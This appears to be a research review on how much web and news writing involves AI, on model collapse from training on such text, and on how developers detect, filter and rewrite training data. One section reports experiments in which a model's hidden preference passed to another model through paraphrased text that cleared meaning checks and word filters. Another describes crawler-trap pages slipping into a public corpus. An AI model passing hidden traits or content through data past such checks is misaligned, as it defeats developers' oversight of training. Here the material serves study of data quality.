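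Giuseppe Russo and colleagues reported in 2025 that reviewers had used AI for at least 15.8% of the peer reviews at ICLR 2024, a large AI conference. They got this figure after subtracting an estimate of the AI detector's false alarms.

| Source | Writing counted | New or existing | AI involvement counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | Web pages in all languages, August 2026 | Existing | Generated or edited | 24% |
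| Visokay and colleagues | English-only web pages, August 2026 | Existing | Generated or edited | 33% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English web pages, July 2026 | Existing | Generated or substantially edited | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English web pages dated after ChatGPT's release | Newer pages only | Generated or substantially edited | 35% |
| Dolezal and colleagues | English websites, mid-2025 | New | Generated or assisted | 35% |
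| Graphite | English articles, early 2026 | New | Mostly AI | 50% |
| Russell and colleagues | US newspaper articles, summer 2025 | New | Generated or mixed | 9% |
| Elazar and Antoniak | Abstracts of computer science papers other than reviews, 2025 | New | Any that the detector flags | 23% |

Every study in the table uses a Pangram detector, alone or with other detectors. Pew points out that its 35% matches the figure from Dolezal and colleagues, but two programs from the same company may make the same errors, so the match is weaker evidence than it looks. Some of the newspaper study's researchers work for Pangram.

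### What people say they do

Surveys and chatbot logs suggest that people use AI more often to edit than to draft. Russell and colleagues cite a 2025 survey in which over half of journalists said they used AI to edit their work, and about a third said they used it to generate text. In the ChatGPT study mentioned earlier, most writing requests were for changes to the user's own text.

The journalists' "over half" and the 9% of newspaper articles are not directly comparable. The survey counted people, who may use AI once a month or in every story, while the detector counted articles, and the two may not cover the same newsrooms. Still, a gap between the figures would be expected if much of the editing is too light to be detected. Chatbot companies' logs are also limited, because they can show that someone asked for a paragraph to be polished but usually not whether anyone published it.

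### What the studies miss

No study here measures autocomplete or light correction well. EditLens learned to score small edits as zero, so a page with forty accepted comma corrections should count as human. Using old pages to estimate false alarms has a similar effect. Writers already had spellcheckers, grammar tools and some autocomplete before 2022, and the correction counts everything they wrote with those tools as human. Elazar and Antoniak argue that this is justified because such tools typically made small, local changes. That was reasonable for the tools of 2020, but as a result the estimates cannot show how much of today's writing is done with their successors.

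Detectors also seem to miss most machine translation. Russell and colleagues had GPT-4.1 translate 300 English articles into twelve languages and reran Pangram on the translations. Translation was far more likely to remove a sign of AI than to add one, and Pangram still classified most of the human-written articles as human. The study tested translation from English, so results could differ for essays translated into English.

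A web study should mostly reach the same results for the five text cases as the detector in the previous section. The translated essay would probably pass as human, and the autocomplete email would not be in the sample because crawlers do not collect private mail.

Articles can also contain AI text without their authors' knowledge. The detector classed one *Calexico Chronicle* story as human-written but marked a quotation in it as AI-generated. The reporter had probably received the quotation in a prepared statement.

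### With and without AI-edited text

Visokay and colleagues and Pew each give a single figure that combines generated and edited pages. But in the newspaper study, Pangram flagged 9.1% of articles, labelling 5.2% of all articles as AI-generated and 3.9% as mixed. Leaving out the mixed articles cuts the total by more than two-fifths.

Excluding mixed text lowers the share much more in the opinion pages of the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the *Wall Street Journal*. Pangram flagged 4.6% of the opinion pieces they published in the summer of 2025, but 86.5% of those flags were for mixed text, and without them the share is about 0.6%. Guest contributors such as politicians and executives accounted for most of the AI use, and they seem mainly to have combined AI text with their own.

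The choice matters far less in Graphite's sample of web articles. GPTZero, one of its three detectors, labelled 6.4% of the articles as mixed, and Pangram found AI-assisted text in 1.9%. Even if all of these appeared after ChatGPT's release, they would make up at most 9% of that period's articles by GPTZero's count and 3% by Pangram's. Some of this difference from newspapers is probably real, since a company that wants hundreds of articles to attract search traffic has little reason to write half of each one by hand.

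But a "mixed" label doesn't reliably identify AI-edited writing. In the newspaper study, Pangram labeled articles "mixed" when some passages looked human and others looked like AI. An op-ed that a chatbot polished throughout may have no passages left that look human, and would then count as AI-generated. An article whose first half was written by a reporter and second half by a chatbot would count as mixed, although nobody had used AI to edit it.

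## Does training on partly AI-written text harm a model?

Visokay and colleagues estimate that about a quarter of web pages now involve AI, so a developer who trains a language model on an unfiltered copy of the web also trains it on the output of earlier models. Researchers worry that this leads to model collapse, in which each generation of models loses some of the variety and accuracy of the one before. Whether an essay polished by AI adds to the problem as much as one generated by AI depends on what causes the loss.

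### A bell curve copied a hundred times

If the heights of a population follow a bell curve with a mean of 170 cm and a standard deviation of 10 cm, the variance (the average squared distance from the mean) is 100. A very simple model of these heights consists of a mean and a variance. We train it by measuring 100 people and calculating both numbers from the sample. We then discard the measurements, draw 100 new heights from the fitted curve, fit a new curve to those, and repeat.

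The fitted variance tends to be slightly too small because the 100 heights are closer, on average, to their own mean than to the true mean. For a sample of n, the expected variance is (n − 1)/n times the variance of the curve that produced it, or 99% when n is 100. Starting from 100, the expected variance falls to 99 after one round, about 98 after two, and 100 × 0.99^100, or about 37, after a hundred. That corresponds to a standard deviation of about 6 cm. If the mean has not changed, the share of people over two metres tall has fallen from one in 740 to about one in three million, although no step removed tall people.

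Dividing by n − 1 instead of n when calculating the variance corrects the bias, but *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) shows that the curve still collapses. The expected variance stays at 100 because a few runs in which it grows balance the many in which it shrinks, but in any single run it heads towards zero. The number of rounds this takes is roughly proportional to n, so with a million samples a round it would take about 10,000 times as long as with a hundred.

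Words can vanish in a similar way. *RAG Collapse* (2026) gives the example of someone who rolls a fair die ten times, never gets a 2, and reweights the die to match the rolls, so that it can no longer roll a 2. By a formula that Suresh and colleagues derive, a word that appears once in a corpus has a 37% chance of disappearing the first time a model learns the word frequencies and generates a new corpus of the same size, and about an 84% chance of disappearing within ten rounds. A word that appears 100 times will almost certainly survive ten rounds. An argument found in only one essay in a collection is about as vulnerable as a word that appears once.

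In these toy models, chance alone takes a long time to eliminate anything common. Real language models can lose variety faster, partly because they never fit their data perfectly. Zibakhsh Shabgahi, Aghazadeh and colleagues (2025) also point out in *FORTIFAI* that systems usually favour probable words when they generate text. This preference would make even a perfect model overproduce common phrasing, however much it wrote.

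In *How to Synthesize Text Data without Model Collapse?*, Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2024) found that generated text spans a narrower range of perplexity than human text. Perplexity measures how hard a text is for a model to predict. A perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely next words. Measured with a Llama 3 model, the perplexity of human texts ranged from about 1 to over 100, while that of textbook-style texts generated by another model fell almost entirely between 0 and 14.

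### Replacing the data or keeping it

Ilia Shumailov and colleagues published the best-known demonstration of collapse in *Nature* in 2024. Each model after the first learned only from text its predecessor had generated, so, as in the bell-curve example, no human data remained after the first round. The output eventually stopped resembling the original data.

Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) dropped that assumption. They kept the original data, added each generation's output to it, and found that the error stopped growing. Ott (2025), in *Context Collapse*, a master's thesis, works out both versions for linear regression, which fits a straight-line relationship to noisy data. After n rounds, the expected error is

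replacing the data: σ²d × n / (T − d − 1)

keeping the data: σ²d × Σₖ 1 / (k(kT − d − 1)), summed over k = 1 to n

Here T is the number of data points added in each round, d is the number of input variables and σ² is the variance of the noise. With 100 points a round, ten variables and a noise variance of 1, both errors start at about 0.11. After 100 rounds the error is 11.2 if each dataset replaces the last, but it never exceeds 0.18 if the developer keeps all the data, even though only 1% of that data is original by then. Keeping the old data limits the damage because each new batch is a smaller share of the total and changes the fit less.

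Bigger datasets also help when no data is kept from earlier rounds. Ott shows that the bell curve keeps some of its width if the number of samples grows fast enough from round to round. If the number doubles each round, from 100 to 200 to 400 and so on, the expected variance falls by only about 2% over all future rounds combined.

Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues reached a more pessimistic conclusion. They argued that even 1% of synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. Similarly, if 99 of every 100 thermometers are accurate and one reads five degrees too high, the average reading is 0.05 degrees too high, whether there are a hundred thermometers or a million. More data removes random error but not this bias. The argument assumes that the synthetic share stays fixed, that its errors lean in a consistent direction and that training treats all the data alike. According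 to Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, the theory rests on simplified models such as regression, and the 1% result comes from a GPT-2 with 124 million parameters trained on a collection of simple stories.

These results are compatible, because extra data can stop improving a model without making each generation worse than the last. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues, whom Ott cites, counted at least eight definitions of model collapse in the literature and argued that many of the catastrophic scenarios depend on unrealistic training set-ups. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) reviews the theoretical work and finds that mixing in clean data reduces collapse for a wide range of simple models, while training only on the previous model's output leads to severe collapse.

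### One round, a thousand models

Kang and colleagues trained more than 1,000 language models to test the effects of synthetic text. The models had up to 3 billion parameters and learned from up to 200 billion tokens (words or fragments of words). The natural text was an unfiltered sample of Common Crawl. A model with 7 billion parameters produced the synthetic text by rephrasing web pages, in the style of Wikipedia or as questions and answers, or by writing new textbook chapters from keywords and outlines. The researchers measured how well each trained model predicted human writing it had not seen.

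| Training text | Result compared with web text alone |
|---|---|
| All rephrased | No better |
| One-third rephrased, two-thirds web | Better, and up to 5 to 10 times faster to the same accuracy with large amounts of data |
| Two-thirds rephrased, one-third web | About as good as the one-third mixture |
| All textbook-style | Clearly worse |
| One-third textbook-style, two-thirds web | Better after about 20 billion tokens |
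| Two-thirds textbook-style, one-third web | Worse |

A finer search over some 400 models, with synthetic shares from 0.5% to 100%, found that the best share of synthetic Wikipedia-style text was about 30%. For textbook-style text, the best share was often below 5% in small runs and rose with scale. Larger models tolerated synthetic text less well than the results for larger datasets suggested. Text from a 70-billion-parameter model was no better for training than text from an 8-billion-parameter model.

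Rephrasing helps partly because the original text is poor. Unfiltered web text includes a lot of clutter, and Kang and colleagues compare the Wikipedia-style rewriting to aggressive filtering. The benefit would presumably be smaller for a developer who starts with well-edited books. Kang and colleagues also measured how well a model predicts text, but did not test whether its writing had become less varied or less accurate.

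Zhu and colleagues found steady harm in a similar one-round test. They trained GPT-2 models with 124 million parameters on mixtures of human text and textbook-style synthetic text. Average perplexity on 22 kinds of human writing rose with the synthetic share, from about 22 with the least synthetic text to about 50 with the most. Selecting synthetic texts that resembled human ones did not help. This fits what Kang and colleagues found for small models and textbook-style text, so the studies conflict less than their main findings suggest.

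### Seven more rounds

A single round cannot show whether damage accumulates. In *Epidemiology of Model Collapse* (June 2026), Wang ran chains of models. Each round began with a fresh copy of the small GPT-2, which Wang trained further on 2,000 text samples, a fixed share from the previous round's model and the rest new samples of real Wikipedia text. The table shows how far each chain's perplexity rose above that of a chain given only real text, whose perplexity stayed near 33.5.

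| Share from the previous model | Extra perplexity after 1 round | Extra perplexity after 7 rounds | Part of the damage done in round 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.80 | 0.93 | 86% |
| 50% | 1.87 | 2.44 | 77% |
| 75% | 3.68 | 5.08 | 72% |
| 100% | 15.49 | 93.45 | 17% |

When a quarter of the text was synthetic, seven rounds of training did little more harm than one, but when all of it was synthetic, the harm grew far beyond what the first round suggested. The share of distinct word pairs in the output, a measure of variety, also fell from 0.68 to 0.38 in the fully synthetic chain. Shakespeare's plays showed the same pattern in the same set-up, with an extra perplexity of 4 when half the text was synthetic and 187 when all of it was.

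A simple calculation explains most of the difference between training on mixed data and training on synthetic data alone. Suppose each copy adds one unit of error, and only the synthetic part of the training data carries old errors forward. If half the data is synthetic, the error is 0.5 after the first round, 0.75 after the second and 0.875 after the third, and it never passes 1. If all the data is synthetic, the error grows by 1 each round without limit. In Wang's tests, chains of models trained on mixed data kept getting slightly worse instead of levelling off completely, so the calculation slightly underestimates the error.

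This depends on fresh human text arriving in every round. Zibakhsh Shabgahi and colleagues tested a harsher case, in which the latest model regenerates all the earlier text and only one new batch of human text arrives at each stage. The human share drops from 100% to about a sixth over six stages, but collapse did not appear reliably in runs with fewer than six stages. Most one-round studies would therefore have missed it.

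Wang also proposes a theory of how contamination spreads, borrowed from epidemiology. Text collections and AI models infect each other, and the infection persists if a reproduction number

R₀ = √(β_D β_M / ((γ_D + μ_D)(γ_M + μ_M)))

is above 1. The β terms are the rates at which models contaminate collections (D) and collections contaminate models (M). The γ terms are the rates of cleaning or retraining, and the μ terms are the rates at which old collections and models drop out of use. Three scenarios give R₀ values of 1.10, 2.62 and 6.63. The rates behind them are rough guesses from public data, and the GPT-2 experiments did not measure them. The theory also counts a collection as infected once its synthetic share passes a certain level, which Wang leaves open, so it assumes a threshold and cannot help anyone choose one.

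On a web with text from many models, errors might partly cancel out because different models make different mistakes. When five models wrote the synthetic text, the extra perplexity after seven rounds was 85.6, compared with 87.6 for one model. When half the training text was synthetic, there was no detectable difference. All five models were copies of GPT-2, so the test may understate how much errors would cancel out among unrelated chatbots.

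### Does editing make writing more alike?

The experiments so far mostly compare human text with text that a model wrote or rewrote entirely. Essays that people polished with a chatbot might keep most of the variety of human writing or lose much of it. Comparing essays before and after editing is one way to find out.

Abdulhai and colleagues did this with the 86 student essays on self-driving cars, using numerical representations of each draft's meaning, like those EditLens relies on. The students' own revisions moved the drafts short distances in various directions, while revisions by three language models moved them further and in much the same direction, into a region no human essay had occupied. Even when told to make only minimal edits, the models used 40% to 87% more adjectives and 31% to 56% fewer pronouns. The students' revisions typically changed the frequency of each word class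 by less than 5%.

In a separate experiment, 100 people wrote essays on whether money leads to happiness, and 55 of them could use a chatbot. Those who let it write much of the text produced essays that closely resembled one another, and the share that took a neutral position was 68.9% higher than among people without access. The 28 who used it little or not at all wrote essays much like those of the group without it. Participants chose how much to use the chatbot, so some of the difference may reflect who they were. For example, people with no strong opinion about money may be more willing to let a chatbot write for them.

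The effect of AI rewriting also depends on the prompt. In *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?*, Inoshita, Omura and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5-mini rewrite 1,375 student essays about car-free cities and the US Electoral College under three different prompts. The essays became much more alike in how their parts fitted together, losing 70% to 78% of the variance, but more varied in the number of perspectives they considered. A more specific prompt, which asked for elements such as counterarguments and rebuttals, also made them more varied in depth of argument. A language model scored all these features, so its preferences may have influenced the results.

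AI use can narrow the range of ideas in a collection of texts without leaving a trace in the wording. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) cites an experiment by Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser in which access to a model's ideas made individual stories better but more similar to one another. If people wrote such stories in their own words, the stories would pass an AI detector, but a collection of them would still contain fewer ideas.

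### What happens when a model trains on edited text

There is little evidence on training with AI-polished writing itself, and the closest experiments differ from it in important ways. Kang and colleagues tested rephrased web pages, an extreme form of polishing in which a person supplied the content and a model chose the words. As training data, these pages behaved much more like human text than like generated text. The same 7-billion-parameter model produced both the rephrased pages and the generated textbooks, so a difference in model ability can't explain the gap. The likely explanation is that the model had a whole page to work from when rephrasing but only some keywords or an outline when writing textbooks, although the two kinds of text also differ in style.

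Zhu and colleagues tested much lighter editing. Their program replaces only the words in a human text to which a Llama 3 model gives a probability of at least 99%, drawing each replacement from the model. They then trained existing models further on specialised texts, either edited or unedited, and compared their average scores on medical, financial and mathematical tests. Models trained on the edited text scored higher in all five comparisons, by 0.3 to 2.3 points out of 100. They also proved, for linear regression, that the error stays below a fixed limit over any number of rounds if each round edits a smaller part of the data than the last.

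This is reassuring only for edits of that kind. When a distribution favours the original word 99 to 1, a draw from it nearly always returns that word, so very little of the text changes. The method also leaves surprising words untouched, and those carry most of the variety. A chatbot polishing an essay tends instead to replace odd phrases with likelier ones and keep the predictable words.

There is also evidence that edited text can pass on a model's habits even when the text's meaning is unchanged. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) told a copy of GPT-4.1 nano that it loved dolphins and had it paraphrase 1,000 sentences on unrelated subjects, such as how microscopes work. A second model discarded paraphrases that were not close enough in meaning to the originals, and a filter removed those with telltale words. Gisler, He and Qiu then trained a fresh copy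 of GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 of the remaining paraphrases. This copy named dolphins as its favourite animal 19 percentage points more often than a copy trained on paraphrases from a model with no such instruction.

The effect was almost as large, at 18 points, when the sentences insulted dolphins. It was 11 points for eagles, 2 to 3 for wolves and elephants, and not statistically significant for owls. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports that a preference for tigers transferred similarly with an open Llama model.

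These were short, intensive training runs on text from a single source, and the model that paraphrased the text was the same one trained on it. An AI model had also written the original sentences. Polished text on the web comes from many chatbots and makes up a small part of the training data, so the effect is probably much weaker there. But a check on whether the text kept its meaning, like the one in the EU's rules, would not detect the effect.

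A better experiment would start with a large collection of human documents from before 2022 and make several versions: spellchecked, lightly polished, heavily polished, translated, and drafted anew from notes on each document. Human copy-editors would revise another version as a control. Researchers would train identical models from scratch on each version, mixed with untouched text at shares such as 10%, 25% and 50%. They would compare the models' accuracy, the variety of their writing, and how much they had picked up the editor's habits. Finally, each trained model would edit the next round's documents, for at least six rounds, since shorter runs can miss collapse. If the lightly polished version matched the human control and the heavily polished one did not, the threshold for training data would lie between light and heavy polishing.

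### Who chose the words and who supplied the facts

Until someone runs such an experiment, the best guide is to separate the possible harms, because they have different causes.

Translation programs and chatbots tend towards common phrasing regardless of who supplied the ideas, so the loss of variety in wording depends on who chose the words. Arguments can also lose variety if the ideas came from AI, even in text that a person typed without help.

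Whether a model picks up errors from AI-written text depends mainly on who supplied the facts and whether anyone checked them. If a chatbot invents a date while expanding someone's notes, a model trained on the result may learn the date as true. The risk is smaller when a chatbot only rewrites an article, because the facts come from the author. Some risk remains because polishing can change the content, as when it added new technical points to some peer reviews and reversed the conclusion of the essay on self-driving cars.

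Inherited style and quirks again depend on who chose the words. In the dolphin experiment, the content of the sentences made almost no difference.

| Test case | Who chose the words | Who supplied the facts and ideas | Likely harm in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spellchecked essay | The person | The person | Almost none |
| Autocomplete email | Mostly the person | Mostly the person | Slightly more uniform phrasing |
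| Polished essay | Both | The person, unless the chatbot adds points | More uniform wording, some inherited habits |
| Translated essay | The model | The person | Uniform wording and inherited habits, but few invented facts |
| Article from notes | The model, then the person | Both | All of these, less so after careful editing |

The same distinction applies to photos. Sina Alemohammad and colleagues have shown that image generators can collapse when they train on their own output, but a night photo that only merges exposures contains nothing a generator made up. A collection with many 100x zoom photos would contain too much average fur and too few unusual coats. The bystander photo has the same problem only in the small patch where the passer-by stood.

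## How do developers separate human from synthetic text in training data?

The harm AI text does in training seems to depend on who chose its words and who supplied its facts, but developers who scrape billions of web pages don't know either. They therefore rely on things they can check easily, such as a page's date, its source, its score from a detector or how well it reads. Many also have models rewrite human pages, and then have to decide how to label the result.

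### Text from before ChatGPT

The simplest rule is to accept only text written before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The detector in *Detecting LLM-Generated Text with Performance Guarantees* (2026) learned what human writing looks like only from text written before that month. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) uses a reference collection of about 600 billion tokens, limited to text written by December 2022 where the source allowed it. That cutoff allows text from ChatGPT's first month.

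Few web pages carry a reliable date of writing, so it is safer to use the date a crawler saved the page. *DatedGPT* (2026) uses crawl dates to build twelve yearly collections, from 2013 to 2024, of about 100 billion tokens each. A crawl date is never earlier than the date of writing, but it can be much later, so a 2022 cut-off would exclude a page written in 2010 but first saved in 2024.

A date rule with a 2022 cut-off counts as human whatever people made with the tools available by then. It accepts an essay that a student put through Google Translate in 2021, but rejects the same essay if it was translated in 2024. It also rejects a spellchecked essay published now. For photographs, the rule would admit merged night photos and exclude images made with the Pixel's generative zoom, which arrived in 2025, but it would also admit pictures from which someone had erased a passer-by with an older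 retouching tool.

Developers of large models want them to know about recent events, so their training data rarely stops at 2022. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) lists stated cut-off dates from June 2024 for GPT-4.1 to June 2026 for Anthropic's current models, and found none for DeepSeek or Qwen. Olmo 3 is an open model whose developers publish its training data. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), most of the text comes from 104 snapshots of the Common Crawl archive, the last from late 2024. The developers filtered the pages by web address, by simple rules about the text and by language, which together removed more than three-quarters of the pool. They then filtered by quality. The listed steps do not include a test for AI text. Growth rates from Visokay and colleagues imply that roughly 11% of web pages involved AI by January 2025, although most of the 104 snapshots are older than ChatGPT.

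### Trusted sources and missing records

Developers can also select whole sources instead of individual pages. *Common Corpus* (2025) presents a large open collection chosen on ethical grounds. Schlag (2026) describes the public web data for the Swiss model Apertus. Its developers excluded sites that had opted out of AI training, which removed 8% of the English text and 4% of the text in other languages. Schlag also lists "non-human text" beside spam among the low-quality material they remove, but the term could mean anything from garbled machine output to a fluent chatbot essay.

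A licence establishes who holds the rights to a text, not who wrote it. When a newspaper licenses its archive to a developer, its AI-written articles are included, and Russell and colleagues' detector flagged 9% of American newspaper articles in the summer of 2025. Trusted sources are therefore most useful when the archive closed before 2022.

Provenance records such as Content Credentials would show directly whether a person or a model wrote a text, but hardly any web text has them. Some records cover whole datasets instead. According to *Copyright in AI Pre-Training Data Filtering* (2025), researchers at the MIT Data Provenance Initiative audited more than 1,800 text datasets and built a tool that lets developers trace a dataset's origins and filter by licence. Developers could use such a record to learn that a collection of questions and answers came from a chatbot, but not to tell whether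 a person wrote a scraped web page.

*Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) shows how synthetic text can pass a developer's filters when there are no records of its origin. Some website owners run Nepenthes, a program that traps AI crawlers in an endless maze of machine-made pages. It generates the text with a Markov chain, a very simple language model that picks each word by looking only at the last few, which produces nonsense such as "was largely outside of the population of Las Vegas". One of these pages ended up in FineWeb, a widely used public corpus built from the Common Crawl web archive, after FineWeb's language filter rated it as English with 98.5% confidence. When the researchers reproduced FineWeb's filtering steps, 3% of the maze pages in the archive survived. Filters that let through obvious nonsense are unlikely to stop fluent chatbot text, and the paper concludes that developers need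 checks on correctness or provenance.

### What a detector filter costs

Suppose a developer has 1,000 pages, 240 of which involve AI, close to the share that Visokay and colleagues estimate for the web. A detector with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity flags 90% of the AI pages and wrongly flags 5% of the human ones. Removing every flagged page discards 216 AI pages and 38 of the 760 human pages. Of the 746 pages that remain, 24 involve AI, so the AI share falls from 24% to about 3%.

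But the 240 pages include any that a person wrote and a chatbot revised. Suppose half were written this way, and the developer counts those pages as human. The collection then has 880 human pages, and the filter removes 108 of the 120 edited pages as well as the original 38.

| | All 240 pages count as AI | The 120 edited pages count as human |
|---|---|---|
| Pages removed | 254 | 254 |
| Human pages among them | 38 | 146 |
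| Share of all human pages lost | 5% | 17% |
| AI pages left among the 746 kept | 24 | 12 |

The detector removed the same pages in both columns. Under the first definition, 85% of them were AI text, but under the second, most were human. The second column somewhat overstates the loss of human text, because detectors are more likely to miss lightly edited pages. If this detector caught only 60% of edited pages, the loss would be 110 human pages, or 12.5%.

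Developers can reduce the detector's false positives by also checking dates. If 560 of the 760 pages that no AI touched also appear, with the same text, in a snapshot from before November 2022, the developer can exempt them. The detector then wrongly removes about 10 untouched pages instead of 38 and catches just as much AI text as before.

The developer can also make the detector more cautious. At a sensitivity of 0.70 and a specificity of 0.99, it would remove 168 AI pages and only about 8 human ones, but the 72 AI pages it missed would make up 9% of the remaining collection. The evidence on training tends to favour the cautious setting. In Wang's chains of small models, a synthetic share of 25% did little cumulative harm as long as new human text kept arriving, so a developer has more reason to keep human text than to remove every AI page.

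### SynthSentry

*SynthSentry* (Myakala, Namburi and colleagues, 2026) scores a whole collection or a slice of it, called a shard, because errors on single pages may average out. It calculates three statistics. The first is variety of vocabulary, the number of different words divided by the total number of words. The second is how steeply word sequences fall in frequency from common to rare, because generated text tends to lose rare ones. The third is how much three small language models' estimates of each document's predictability differ, because they usually differ less for generated text.

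The program compares these statistics with those of a sample of text from before chatbots, using the Mahalanobis distance:

s = √((f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ))

Here f is the list of three statistics for the collection, μ is the list of their averages in the old text, and Σ records how much each one varies there and how they vary together. With one statistic, the score is the number of standard deviations from the average. If variety of vocabulary averages 0.70 in old text with a standard deviation of 0.02, a collection at 0.64 scores 3. With several statistics, Σ prevents the same change from being counted twice when two of them usually move together. A collection that scores above a threshold is classified as contaminated.

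This approach defines a collection as synthetic to the degree that its statistics differ from those of older writing. The definition is unusual because it doesn't depend on whether a model wrote any given page, and every page in a shard is treated the same way.

The score ranked 36 tiny collections well by degree of contamination, with a rank correlation of 0.93, but vocabulary alone did better, at 0.97. The researchers wrote the contaminating text by hand in repetitive sentences, which makes its limited vocabulary easy to spot. In a second test, on single documents from four small language models, the ranking scores were between 0.81 and 0.97. Each comparison used only 12 human and 12 generated documents, and the largest generator had 135 million parameters, so these figures are almost no evidence of how the score would perform on text from a current chatbot.

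The researchers also tried to show that removing the suspicious shards helps a model. They hid eight invented facts in a collection of 37 shards, 70% of it contaminated, and trained a small model on what was left after removing different proportions of the shards, starting with the worst. With nothing removed, the model remembered all eight facts when the contamination was hand-written and seven when a language model had produced it, so there was no damage for the filter to repair. Recall stayed the same until the researchers had removed 60% of the shards. At 75%, it fell to six and five facts respectively, because the filter was by then deleting the facts. Myakala and colleagues attribute these results to their design, in which the model saw the small collection so many times that it memorised everything. It is still unclear whether this kind of screening improves a model.

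It would also take a lot of computation. Running the three language models took at least 3,674 hours of one processor core per billion tokens. A collection of 17.5 trillion tokens would take more than 7,000 years on a single core, although graphics chips and batching would cut the time considerably. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes how the Russian company Yandex handled a similar problem when it chose fact-rich pages for an open model. Its best classifier would have needed more than 200,000 hours of graphics-chip time to read the whole corpus. Yandex used faster classifiers to discard most pages first, so the best one read only about 5% of them, and the process still kept about 95% of the relevant pages. An AI detector could work in the same way.

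### Whose writing disappears

A 5% false-alarm rate is an average, and detectors wrongly flag some kinds of text more often than others. Visokay and colleagues measured false-alarm rates of 4.5% for English pages and 28.5% for pages that mix English with another language. Suppose a collection contains 900 English pages and 100 mixed ones, all written by humans, and a developer deletes every page that a detector flags. At those rates, the filter removes about 41 English pages and 29 mixed ones, and the share of mixed pages falls from 10% to under 8%. The loss is the same even if page templates triggered most of the false alarms.

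Like some of the detectors described earlier, SynthSentry could penalise non-native writers, because a narrow vocabulary raises its score. Myakala and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test it on writing by non-native speakers or on plain-language and accessibility material, where wrong removals would affect groups already underrepresented in training data. They found that with a badly chosen threshold, SynthSentry flagged 21% of clean encyclopedic, legal and clinical text, four times the intended rate. Setting the threshold on a separate sample of clean text brought the rate in every domain to between 4% and 7%, though most of the test texts were made from templates.

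Filtering out synthetic text would remove some people's pages from the training data even if the detector made no mistakes. Someone who writes in Portuguese and publishes a chatbot's English translation, or who dictates because typing is painful and has a chatbot tidy the transcript, has published wording that came largely from a model. Removing the page may delete the only copy of that person's account in the collection. Developers could instead keep the page as evidence of what the person thinks but give it less weight as a sample of English.

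Myakala and colleagues advise developers to track what a filter removes as well as how it affects accuracy. Removals are easy to check on pages from before 2022, because deleting any of them is almost certainly a mistake. Developers can count these mistakes by language or type of site. They have no such check for text by people who rely on newer tools.

### Filters that reward fluent text

Nearly every large corpus passes through a quality filter, which selects pages by how useful they are for training, regardless of who wrote them. FineWeb-Edu is one of the best-known open examples. *SmolLM2* (2025) describes it as 1.3 trillion tokens that a classifier trained on ratings from a Llama 3 model labeled "educational".

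Developers trained some of these classifiers using AI text as examples of good text. According to *Train a Unified Multimodal Data Quality Classifier with Synthetic Data* (2025), the DCLM researchers used model-written instructions and answers as examples of good text and ordinary web pages as examples of bad text. *GneissWeb* (2025) describes a classifier whose good examples included high-quality synthetic text. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (2026), rephrasing a page in the style of Wikipedia raised its educational score, which can be enough to get it into the training data.

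A filter of this kind could increase the share of AI text. If it kept 10% of human pages and 20% of AI pages, the 1,000 pages in the earlier example would shrink to 76 human and 48 AI pages, raising the AI share from 24% to 39%. If it instead kept only 5% of the AI pages because most were advertising filler, the share would fall to 14%. These rates are invented, and real ones probably differ from filter to filter.

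Quality filters also make far more mistakes than a decent AI detector, and developers accept those mistakes. Yandex searched the web for pages that answered its test questions and checked whether its corpus contained them. It had never collected 41% of these pages, its filters had discarded 24%, and 35% remained. The filters had therefore removed about four in ten of the useful pages that Yandex had collected.

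### Rewriting human pages on purpose

Wang and Renda (2026), in *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, describe synthetic rewrites as "now a standard ingredient of pretraining corpora". To make them, a developer asks a chat model to put the content of a web page into another form. A notice that the main street closes to cars on Saturdays and that drivers can park behind the library might become a short encyclopedia entry, a question with its answer ("Where can drivers park?"), and a short lesson on town planning. The developer then trains on a mix of these versions and original pages.

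Developers rewrite training text to show a model the same fact in several wordings, which teaches it better than repeating one page. Yandex kept three kinds of rewriting after other methods failed to help at full scale: adding context, changing the style, and writing questions with answers. Wang and Renda found that a model trained on rewrites of its own training data, produced by another model of the same size, beat the best run on the natural text alone at every size up to 3 billion parameters.

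*Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) says that the company DatologyAI generated more than 8 trillion synthetic tokens for Arcee's Trinity models, about 6.5 trillion of them by rephrasing web pages. The largest Trinity model drew its text from a mix of 20 trillion tokens, so synthetic text may make up as much as 40% of that mix. The same method, described in *BeyondWeb* (2025), helped produce the 7 trillion tokens behind an earlier Arcee model. *K2-V2* (2025) describes a more conservative approach, in which the developers prefer natural text at first and want any synthetic text to start from an existing document. Even so, they had a small Mistral model turn their documents into about 950 billion words of questions and answers.

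Nearly all of this documentation calls the rewritten text synthetic. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) describes rephrasing web pages into a corpus called FinePhrase, and *Synthetic Rewriting as a Quality Multiplier* (2026) describes the same practice on a smaller scale for Portuguese.

| Documentation | What the model produced | Amount | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* | Rephrased web pages | About 6.5 trillion tokens | Synthetic |
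| *K2-V2* | Questions and answers from documents | About 950 billion words | Synthetic |
| *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* | Rephrased web pages | 486 billion tokens | Synthetic |
| *Synthetic Rewriting as a Quality Multiplier* | Portuguese text in four new styles | About 30 billion tokens | Synthetic |
| *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* | Rewritten web pages, solutions to existing problems | Not given by type | Semi-synthetic |
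| *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* | Problems and solutions from scratch | Not given by type | Fully synthetic |

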